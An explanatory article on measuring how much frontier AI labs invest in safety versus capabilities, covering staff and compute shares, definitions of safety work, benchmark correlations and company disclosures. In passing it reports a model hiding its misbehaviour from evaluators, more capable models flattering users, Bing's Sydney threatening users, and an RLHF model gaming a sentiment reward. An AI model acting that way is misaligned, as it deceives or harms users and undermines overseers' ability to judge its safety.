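# Measuring how much frontier AI labs invest in safety compared with capabilities

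## What is being measured, and how a safety share is calculated

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models among the most capable of their time. These labs do a lot of capabilities work, which is research and engineering that enables models to do more, or to do it more cheaply. They also do technical safety research, which aims to make advanced models less likely to cause serious harm. This includes alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and tests for dangerous capabilities. Several labs say they put safety first, or that they want safety research to stay ahead of their models' capabilities, and outsiders have tried to check these claims with numbers.

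Testing whether a lab favours safety over capabilities requires comparing its investment in the two. A lab can employ many excellent safety researchers and still put nearly all of its effort into making models more powerful.

The strategy behind the claim is called differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in a 2002 paper on existential risks, which are risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Bostrom thought that a ban would probably fail to stop any feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people could still influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He therefore advised slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.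 The introductory article *Differential technological development* quotes Bostrom's 2019 wording, which also recommends both.

OpenAI made a comparable promise in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023). It wrote that safety and capabilities often have to advance together and that talking about them separately is "a false dichotomy", but that "it's important that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress increases". The promise concerns progress rather than staff or money, and neither kind of progress has an agreed unit. It also requires only that the ratio rise, so a lab could keep it while the ratio remained very low.

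A company can make such statements while its capabilities work moves very fast. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI had described how it uses AI to speed up its own research, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Neither publication shows how the company allocates its researchers and computers.

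### The fraction and its denominator

The most common way to put a number on the comparison is a safety share:

safety share = safety resources ÷ a stated total

The resources may be people, computing power, money or papers. The total should count the same resource, but there are usually several reasonable totals to choose from, and the choice can affect the share more than anything the lab does. Suppose a firm has 4,000 employees, including 400 research staff, of whom 100 work on safety. The safety share is 25% of research staff or 2.5% of employees. Both figures are correct, and the firm's recruiters and critics would presumably each quote the one that suits them.

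Research staff is the better denominator for judging priorities, because salespeople and lawyers do neither safety nor capabilities research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar boundary for tracking how far AI takes over AI research. It suggests counting researchers by team and leaving out people who build products on top of existing models, as well as business, marketing and legal staff. But under this boundary, the invented firm could raise its safety share from 25% to 33% by reclassifying 100 of its capabilities engineers as product staff, without changing anyone's work. The numerator is also hard to measure, because people disagree about which work counts as safety.

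Safety's share of compute, the computing power on which labs train and run models, also depends on which total is used, because labs use compute to serve customers as well as to do research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a lab that is assumed to start with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Safety gets 5% of all compute but 9.1% of R&D compute, the part used for experiments and training. If the lab then buys enough new chips to double the compute that serves customers, safety falls to 3.4% of all compute, even though the amount of compute for safety research hasn't changed. Its share of R&D compute stays at 9.1%. A lab can also define the total as of a particular date, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured up to then.

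Judging whether a lab is moving towards safety requires tracking its safety share over time, because the raw count and the share can move in opposite directions. If safety staff grow from 100 to 150 while capabilities staff grow from 1,000 to 2,000, the number of safety staff rises by half, but their share of the two groups combined falls from 9.1% to 7.0%. The share rises only when safety grows by a larger percentage than capabilities, so this lab would have needed 200 safety staff to keep its share constant. Net additions show the trend more clearly than either total. Safety received 50 of the 1,050 additional staff, or 4.8%, about half its original share.

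Whether the amount of safety research or its share matters more depends on how safety problems arise. If there is a more or less fixed list of problems, the amount matters, and 50 more people working on safety is good news. If every stronger model brings new problems, safety research has to keep pace with capabilities, and the share matters more. The two measures can give very different pictures when applied to compute. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so a lab that keeps 5% for safety and 50% for capabilities uses eight times as much compute on each after 18 months, while the shares stay the same. Gan's model assumes that the growth of safety knowledge depends on the share of compute rather than the amount, but nobody has shown which view is right. If a lab published both the amount and the share, readers would not have to guess either figure.

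### Inputs, outputs and practices

Staff, compute and money are input measures. They come closest to revealing a lab's priorities because the lab could have used each researcher or chip for something else. Labs probably already have the records. Chan and colleagues say that personnel departments keep staff counts by role, and they expect labs to track compute meticulously, though they rate compute figures as highly sensitive because competitors could learn from them. Their list of compute uses runs from early training to serving customers but has no separate line for safety, so a lab could publish every item on it without revealing a safety share.

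To conclude from inputs that a lab is advancing safety faster than capabilities, one would want safety's share of research staff or R&D compute under the same definition for several years, with safety growing faster than capabilities. One would also need evidence that the extra resources reduce risk, but Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces hazard, the monthly chance of a catastrophe. The paper tests minimum shares of compute for safety under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works, adjusting the rule in each case to use the same one-year allowance for delay. The minimum shares cut the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points. In a separate calculation where safety research achieves nothing, they raise it by 5.4 points, because the lab spends longer operating each dangerous model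 and learns nothing in the meantime. The model's inputs are judgments, not estimates, so the particular numbers deserve little weight, but the width of the range is a good reason not to treat a safety share as a measure of safety.

Output measures, such as counts of published papers, avoid some of these problems, but they would need to cover everything a lab produces. Labs rarely publish the research that improves their best models, so safety can make up a large share of a lab's published work but a small share of all its work. Even a complete count would treat a breakthrough and a minor result as equal. Two of the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose might come closer to OpenAI's ratio of progress. One compares how quickly AI systems improve at safety research tasks and at capabilities research tasks. The other compares how much safety teams and teams that train new models say AI speeds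 up their work. Both track how much AI could accelerate each kind of research, rather than what the research achieves. Chan and colleagues add that safety is harder to measure than capabilities, partly because a model that hides its misbehaviour can obscure whether safety is improving.

Practice measures record what a lab does or promises to do about risk, such as whether it tests models for dangerous capabilities before release and whether it has a safety framework (a published policy on which capabilities are dangerous and what the company will do when they appear). Outside groups turn this evidence into scorecards. A practice supports the claim of differential development when it has changed what the lab built or when, for example by delaying a release, stopping a training run, or adding a running cost that the company accepted. A lab whose policy has never had such an effect could still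 be developing capabilities as fast as it can. Chan and colleagues raise a related concern that managers may easily grant exceptions to written rules for what AI systems may do inside a company, and that human approval may be perfunctory. Safety frameworks could be weakened in the same way.

Read strictly, Bostrom's idea is a more demanding standard than any of these measures, because it concerns the order in which technologies reach the world, not the balance inside one company. A lab with a high safety share may still hasten dangerous capabilities if its progress leads competitors to speed up. Rivals may also all adopt a safety method published by a lab with a low share. Nor does a share show whether a lab is restraining its capabilities work, since a lab could devote half its research to safety while doubling its capabilities work every year.

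### The one-third proposal

A safety share of 9% can be judged high or low only against a standard. The best-known proposed standard comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in which Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Insurance Journal (2023) reported the first version that October and noted that its authors included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

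Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. They argue that training bigger models with more computing power improves many capabilities but cannot solve the open safety problems, which are unlikely to disappear as models improve. Since so little work has gone into many of these problems, more research may well make progress. They also think being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early.

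This is a good case for spending much more than 1–3%, but it doesn't show why the share should be one-third, and the proposal is less precise than it looks. Bengio and colleagues describe one-third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". But if every research dollar goes to either safety or capabilities, a lab that spends one-third on safety spends twice as much on capabilities. The two amounts match only if another third of the budget goes to something else. The numerator is also broader than technical safety research, since it includes work on bias, on representing the values of many populations, and on defences against misuse of AI.

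The deeper objection is that no fixed share follows from the size of a risk, however large. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, works through the economics for society as a whole. If s is the share of income that people spend on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the probability of extinction, V is the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of one year's consumption, and η is the effectiveness of the spending, measured as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones's cautious starting values are 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V, which multiply to 1.8%. The product would still be 1.8% if the risk were ten times as large and the spending a tenth as effective. If spending has no effect, the best share is zero whatever the risk.

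Jones does not use this to defend low spending. The full model gives spending of 15.8% of GDP at its baseline values, and at least 1% a year in most of the cases it covers. In the cases where it gives zero, the risk is low and spending is ineffective. These figures are shares of national income, so they cannot be applied to a lab's budget. But how much a lab should spend also depends on how effective the spending is, which nobody has measured.

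A more recent standard uses a different total, all of a lab's compute. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals published in August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests for example that a lab should use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. This is far stricter than requiring one-third of R&D compute for safety, because it leaves at most 5% of the lab's compute for everything else. The table compares it with Gan's starting allocation and with one-third applied to R&D compute.

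| Allocation | Customers | Capabilities | Safety | Safety as share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's starting allocation | 45% | 50% | 5% | 9% |
| One-third of R&D compute, same customer share | 45% | 37% | 18% | 33% |
| AI Futures Project's example minimums | 70% | 5% | 25% | 83% |

The AI Futures Project prefers a well-run limit on risk to a constant percentage of compute. It argues that a constant percentage gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, but that time is more useful later, when the danger is greater and the models can help with safety research. It acknowledges that compute shares are easier to verify, and that a limit on risk would depend on the judgment of outside assessors whom companies would try to sway. The best defence of any fixed share, including one-third, is probably that an auditor can check it without first settling how dangerous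 AI is.

Checking whether a company meets a minimum safety share of compute still requires knowing which compute went to safety. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find this very difficult, because most research will probably mix safety with capabilities. It therefore proposes starting the minimum at around 5%, so that little would go wrong even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. Companies would also have to publish the results and, with limited exceptions, the code. A lab that passed off capabilities work as safety would then be funding research that its competitors could use.

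## Which work counts as safety

Calculating a safety share requires deciding which work counts as safety. The narrowest common definition covers technical research to prevent catastrophes caused by people misusing a powerful model, for example to make a biological weapon, or by its developers losing control of it. Wider definitions add some or all of product safety, security, reliability, fairness and policy work. Product safety means protecting current products and their users, for example with content filters, abuse detection and training models to refuse harmful requests.

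### Narrow and wide definitions

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call the wide view the Safety Conception. On this view, safety research is any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, so work on bias or privacy counts as much as work on human extinction. The narrow view, which they call the Catastrophic Conception, concerns only or mainly catastrophes from future systems. They find it in the self-descriptions of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, and the AI Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work. Many people switch between the two views, giving a wide definition and then talking mostly about catastrophe.

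Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the wide definition because they think it explains what the field's research has in common, and that a narrow label leads funders and policymakers to neglect work that would reduce harm. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, adds that equating safety with existential risk may put off people who doubt that risk but care about safety. These are good reasons to run a broad research field, but weaker reasons to use a wide definition when checking whether a lab's safety research is keeping up with dangerous capabilities. Under a wide definition, a lab's safety share could rise simply because it gained customers and needed more people to catch abuse.

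The labs tend to define safety broadly. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes safety as enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones, a definition that could cover almost any work on a product's faults. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap has four parts: security against theft and sabotage of its models, safeguards against dangerous use, alignment, and policy.

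Outsiders who count technical research often use a narrower definition of safety. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers research on developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. It excludes fixes for models already in use, tools that make models harder to steal, and work on the wider systems around AI, such as using AI to improve cybersecurity. Under this definition, most of Anthropic's security and policy work would not count.

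*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) uses a different kind of narrow definition, which limits safety to preventing unintended harm when nobody is attacking the system. A chatbot's accidental mistakes would then be a safety problem, while a terrorist's attempt to get weapons advice from it would presumably be a security problem. So two people who both use narrow definitions can disagree widely about which projects count as safety.

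### Training from human feedback

Some work serves both safety and capabilities under any definition. The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Researchers originally developed RLHF as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots much more helpful, so companies have a strong commercial reason to use it.

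Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that no clear boundary separates safety research from capabilities research. They found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and put 31 of them in a category for improving human feedback. Someone who regards that whole category as capabilities work would count only 49 safety papers. But the category includes methods with little commercial use so far, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

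Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, defended this research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thinks the simplest plausible way to align AI is for people, perhaps with AI help, to judge a model's actions and train it towards the ones they rate highly. He expects this to run into trouble eventually, because some bad actions look fine. More advanced methods that might help, such as debate, also require models to learn from expensive human judgments, and before 2017 most of the machine-learning researchers Christiano talked to thought that was impractical. He argues that getting the basic version to work would make the advanced versions possible and let researchers study its real failures instead of guessing at them.

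Christiano also argued that RLHF had done little to speed up AI, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and companies would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He thought holding it back would have led people to underestimate existing models, and progress would have been more abrupt when they found out. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

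Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had caused the equivalent of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how much the underlying models had improved.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so the extra $10 billion was 2–5% of it. Christiano accepted that this was plausible and guessed that the extra money would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) by one or two weeks. Habryka expected it to speed up progress three to five times as much per dollar as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards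 general intelligence.

The case for RLHF is strongest on how research builds on earlier research and much weaker on commercial importance. Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line" shortly after the launch of ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. But that figure doesn't show how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF rather than from being a free and convenient website. Habryka also cited the first version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which threatened users. He took it to be a commercially unviable product trained by the next best method to RLHF, but he relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

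Another critic pointed out that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, its safety benefits would have arrived too. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters a lot. This is true, but it applies equally to the harm from speeding up AI. Some safety researchers also doubt the benefits. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* includes the worry that reinforcement learning makes models more goal-directed, and retells Christiano's story of a model that OpenAI rewarded so strongly for positive sentiment that it responded to every prompt by describing a wedding party.

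Even if Christiano is right that the RLHF research was worth doing, not all of it necessarily counts as safety work. He says that improving RLHF isn't automatically alignment research and that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. Training models to answer correctly when people can't check the answers would probably qualify, but making an assistant more pleasant to talk to would not.

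One way to handle such work is to give it its own category. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into capabilities, "alignment capabilities" (such as better ways to train helpful and harmless chatbots) and "alignment science" (such as interpretability). If a lab published its staff or compute under these three headings, readers could calculate the safety share with and without counting alignment capabilities as safety.

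### Interpretability and automated alignment research

Interpretability is a harder case because its benefits to both safety and capabilities are mostly indirect. Researchers hope it will reveal whether a model is deceiving people or has dangerous goals. But Delaney and colleagues note that understanding models better could also make it easier to design more useful ones, and that nobody knows which capabilities would result. Interpretability made up 19 of the 80 papers they examined, and interpretability and human feedback together made up 50, so leaving out every kind of research that might help capabilities would remove most of the published work.

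Automated alignment research is alignment research done by AI systems. OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to use AI first to help people evaluate more complex models, and later to come up with new alignment techniques. An AI system that is good at this would probably also be good at capabilities research, since both involve writing code, running experiments and interpreting results. In *Research and releases*, a list on its safety pages, OpenAI puts a report on how coding agents speed up its research next to its reports on misaligned models.

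One reasonable approach is to count building a general AI researcher as capabilities, and the compute the system later uses on alignment questions as safety. This requires records of what the system worked on, and someone must still decide which questions are about alignment.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

One could try to avoid arguments about purpose by measuring what the research improves. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether models' scores on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) mostly reflect how capable the models are. If they do, a lab can train a bigger model, get a higher safety score and advertise it as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

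The researchers first gave each model a capabilities score. They collected the models' results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each benchmark's results to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these results that varied most across models, and used that sum as the capabilities score. Among the 26 chat models in the main analysis, this score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in benchmark results.

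Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, with every safety benchmark scored so that higher meant safer. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. They repeated this using training computing power instead of the capabilities score for the 21 chat models where they could estimate it. For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40% as low.

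| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| ANLI | Text questions chosen to fool older models | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
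| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with misleading changes | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | A harder version of AdvGLUE | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Fair decisions about people | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| GCG | Resisting automatically optimised attacks | −28.4% | −9.2% |
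| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to bypass safeguards | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoiding bias when information is missing | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| TAP | Resisting attacks written by another model | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −81.1% to −87.5% | −83.0% to −91.1% |

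Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked models' capabilities. The negative figures at the bottom are more worrying, because more capable models did worse on those benchmarks. They flattered users more and contained more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

Benchmarks that seem to test the same thing can have very different correlations with capabilities. More capable models were better at recognising moral considerations but behaved no better in the text games. On a version of BBQ where the text supplies the missing information, the correlation with capabilities rose to 76.8%. Measures of calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, also differed. The Brier score, a common measure, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it depends on accuracy as well as calibration. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of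 only 20.1%.

Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that making models bigger won't solve, and that anyone who introduces a safety benchmark should report how strongly it correlates with capabilities. They don't claim that a low correlation makes a benchmark good.

Readers of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a companion post to the paper, raised two main objections. First, newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so the correlation may reflect the history of AI development rather than anything about the benchmark. Second, a lab could lower a correlation by choosing different models. One of the paper's authors agreed that the correlations don't show causes and may not hold for future models, but defended them as a practical starting point and said they are best calculated among models trained in similar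 ways.

Second, a correlation doesn't show how much a score changes. If models of very different abilities score between 60% and 62% on a safety test, their scores could correlate almost perfectly with ability, but a safety technique that raised the score to 80% would still have a much larger effect. The same author also accepted this point.

Some of the benchmarks also make the finding look more surprising than it is. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions whose creators hoped it would help researchers study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A high score on it isn't evidence that a model is safe. And a correlation across models can't show what a particular project achieved. A researcher might make one model more truthful without making it more capable, even though truthfulness usually rises with capability. Ren and colleagues recognise that people can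 compare techniques on the same model, but they think once a benchmark becomes popular, labs will be tempted to raise their scores by improving capabilities.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour often correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same kind, although the correlations with capability were negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Safety tests with the same label often ranked models differently, and results were more alike between tests with the same scoring format than between tests of the same concept. A lab therefore can't show progress on bias by reporting one score, though the tests may still be sound, since a concept like bias may have several distinct parts.

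Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied tests for AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools. In one test, R-Judge, models judge which records of agents' behaviour are unsafe. The main R-Judge score correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, but the share of harmless records that models correctly recognised correlated at only 0.16. The second correlation was 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had tested nine models, and it fell as they added more. Ren and colleagues used more models than this, but their exact percentages probably also depend on which models they chose.

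### Three rules for sorting projects

The simplest rule is to classify work by the researcher's intent, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition does. This rule can be applied before a project has any results, and research that fails can still count as safety research. But outsiders can't observe intent, and anyone can claim to be working on safety. The same technique would also count as safety when one researcher uses it to study alignment but not when another uses it to develop a commercial chatbot.

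Sorting work by team name requires only a staff list, but the result depends on which teams count as safety teams. Anthropic lists 221 posts under seven of its research teams, assuming that none appears twice. The Alignment team has 51 of them, or 23%. Adding Interpretability raises the share to 39%, then adding the Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models' capabilities, raises it to 56%, and adding Societal Impacts raises it to 67%. Ren and colleagues complain that people often treat research as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher released it. Sorting by team can also miss safety work done elsewhere, since OpenAI (2024) says that its safety work has always happened across the company. Paper counts can sort by title instead, as Finke did with the help of a language model in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*

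Under the remaining rule, a project counts as safety if it improves safety more than capabilities. This rule is the closest to the idea of differential technological development but the hardest to apply. Nobody knows a project's effects when it starts, and Ren and colleagues left interpretability out of their study because it had no well-established benchmarks.

| Work | Author's intent | Team's name | Effect on capabilities |
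|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Safety for Christiano, often commercial for product teams | Changes when a product team takes over | Large or small, depending on whom one believes |
| Interpretability | Usually safety | Safety, if one counts the team | Unknown |
| Building AI systems to do alignment research | Safety | Depends on who builds them | Probably large |
| Removing weapons knowledge from a model | Safety | Safety, if a safety team does it | Reduces a dangerous capability |

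The rules agree most on the last row, but little research falls into it. Delaney and colleagues found only two papers on making models forget dangerous knowledge. For the larger areas of research, someone has to decide whether each project counts as safety and explain why.

### Ten projects, two safety shares

Suppose a lab has ten projects and measures staff in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE equals one person working full time. The narrow definition of safety work includes only technical research aimed at preventing catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The wide definition also includes product safety, security, reliability, fairness and policy.

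| Invented project | FTE | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a larger general model | 90 | No | No |
| Train better coding agents | 40 | No | No |
| Use human feedback to make a chatbot helpful and harmless | 20 | No | Yes |
| Filter content and detect abuse | 14 | No | Yes |
| Protect models from theft | 10 | No | Yes |
| Reduce factual errors and bias | 8 | No | Yes |
| Study AI regulation | 2 | No | Yes |
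| Interpret what happens inside models | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Test for bioweapon and cyberattack capabilities | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Build AI systems to do alignment research | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | **200** | **16** | **70** |

The narrow safety share is 16 ÷ 200, or 8%. The wide share is 70 ÷ 200, or 35%, which would meet the one-third standard if that standard applied to staff. Counting projects instead of people raises the shares to 30% and 80%, because the two capabilities projects have so many people.

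The human-feedback project matters most among the disputed ones. If a critic reclassifies it as capabilities work, the wide share drops to 25% and the lab no longer meets the standard. Reclassifying the automated alignment project as well would reduce the wide share to 23% and the narrow share to 6%.

The two shares can also show different trends. If the lab moves ten people from training the larger model to filtering content, the wide share rises from 35% to 40% and the narrow share stays at 8%. If a lab published its staff numbers by project, as in this table, readers could calculate the share under whichever definition they prefer.

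## What companies disclose about their safety resources

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asks AI companies directly about their safety staff in a survey for its scorecard, the *AI Safety Index*. For the 2026 edition, published in July, it asked companies to name any teams that focus mainly on technical safety research, describe what they do, and give the approximate number of full-time equivalent researchers and research engineers on them. Five of the nine companies in the index returned the survey, but only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, which it reported as "10+".

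OpenAI named the leaders of its Safety Systems and Alignment groups and listed eight subteams and projects, including interpretability, dangerous-capability tests and automating alignment research. Anthropic listed alignment science, interpretability, safeguards, its frontier red team "and more". Meta named one team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment, and another for AI security. None of the three said how many people work on these teams.

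The published table has no answer from Google DeepMind. The company's answer was also missing from the previous edition, so an editing mistake is not the most likely explanation. Still, this may not be a refusal, because the table contains at least one editing mistake. Under another question, a comment about Google's model Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in both OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's columns.

The only staff number in the 2026 survey, Z.ai's ten or more people, is for a Safety Center whose mission is "immediate product safety", such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and building classifiers that detect harmful content. The institute had asked companies to distinguish such work from longer-term research. Under a narrow definition of safety, none of these people would count.

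### Three surveys compared

The Future of Life Institute asked AI labs twice in 2025 how many people they had working on safety. In the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025), Elon Musk's xAI reported three people on a team that did both longer-term research and product safety, and one person on a separate product safety team. This is the most precise answer any lab has given. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, replied that the information was confidential. In the winter edition (2025), Z.ai gave a figure of 20 to 30, but xAI's answer was missing.

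| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Topics, no number | Teams, no number | Teams, no number |
| Anthropic | No survey response | Teams, no number | Teams, no number |
| Google DeepMind | No survey response | No answer shown | No answer shown |
| Meta | No survey response | No survey response | Teams, no number |
| xAI | 3 + 1 | No answer shown | No survey response |
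| Z.ai | Confidential | 20–30 | 10+ |

The two Z.ai figures in the last row cover different teams, so they don't show that the company halved its safety staff in about six months. The winter figure covered the evaluation, safety and post-training teams, while the 2026 figure covered only the Safety Center. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, includes a lot of ordinary product development, so the earlier figure probably included people who did little safety work. Z.ai also declined to describe the teams' missions when it gave that earlier figure, whereas OpenAI had described its teams but not said how many people were in them. Sorting staff into product safety and technical safety research requires both the descriptions and the headcounts.

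The institute did not ask companies for their total research staff, so even better answers would not have shown what share of those staff work on safety. If Anthropic had reported 200 technical safety staff, readers would have had to find its total research staff elsewhere, and the two figures might have used different dates or definitions of research. The institute could fix this by also asking for the total number of researchers and research engineers.

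The institute asked companies to count each person once, according to their main team. This prevents a lab from counting the same researcher under both interpretability and alignment, but it ignores how people spend their time. Ten engineers on a capabilities team who each spend 30% of their time on safety would add nothing to the count, although together they do as much safety work as three full-time people. A safety team of 20 that spent half its time preparing products for release would still count as 20. For a lab with many people in mixed roles, the count could be too high or too low.

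### What financial accounts show

Public companies must publish audited accounts, and those that do a lot of research usually report research and development as a separate expense. For an AI lab, this would normally include researchers' pay, computing power for experiments and training, contractors, and part of the cost of equipment and offices. US accounting rules require a company to disclose its total research and development expense but do not require it to break that total down by project or purpose, so an interpretability researcher's salary and the cost of training a larger model can go into the same figure.

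Some safety spending may also be recorded outside research and development. A company might count its abuse investigators as a cost of serving customers and its policy staff as general administration. Breaking down the research and development figure would therefore be enough to measure spending on technical safety research, but probably not on safety in the wide sense.

A new US rule requires public companies to break down their main expense lines into categories such as employee pay and depreciation, starting with financial years that begin after mid-December 2026. Investors will be able to see how much of a lab's research spending goes on people, but not what those people work on. Companies must also report separately on their main business segments, but a segment is normally a part of the business that earns revenue, which a safety team does not. Google DeepMind is even harder to assess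 from accounts because its parent company, Alphabet, reports the cost of developing its general AI models together with various shared corporate costs.

### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public led to the first detailed financial disclosures from a company that presents itself as focused on safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. An independent trust, whose members are meant to have expertise in AI safety and other fields, can generally elect a majority of the board.

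These arrangements affect who makes decisions, but they do not commit Anthropic to any level of safety spending. The stated purpose also covers both safety and capabilities work, since "responsible development" includes building more powerful models. The directors could reasonably argue that spending either 5% or 50% of the research budget on safety was consistent with that purpose.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (November 2026) describes a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56–63 billion before costs. US rules require a company to explain how it will use the proceeds of an offering and give approximate amounts for each main purpose. But a company with no specific plan for much of the money can say so and give its general reasons for raising it. The rules would therefore allow a lab to raise $60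 billion without earmarking any of it for safety.

The filing has more information about computing power. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) reports that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third is estimated to have gone to serving customers. R&D therefore used at least $4.4 billion of compute in six months. This sets a minimum for total R&D compute, but calculating safety's share would also require knowing how much of that compute went to safety.

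The total has also grown so quickly that dollar amounts are misleading. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. In all of 2023 it was $433 million. If a lab with these budgets had spent 10% on safety in 2023 and 1% in 2026, its annual safety spending would still have risen about ninefold, from $43 million to $400 million.

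A company writing for investors may have reason to play down its commitment to safety, while a lab answering a safety organisation's survey has reason to exaggerate it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic wanted to claim an important mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and so played down both the danger from AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, the filing may understate how much Anthropic cares about safety. Still, investors can sue over false statements in a registration statement such as an S-1, so a safety figure in one would be more credible than the same figure in a survey or a blog post.

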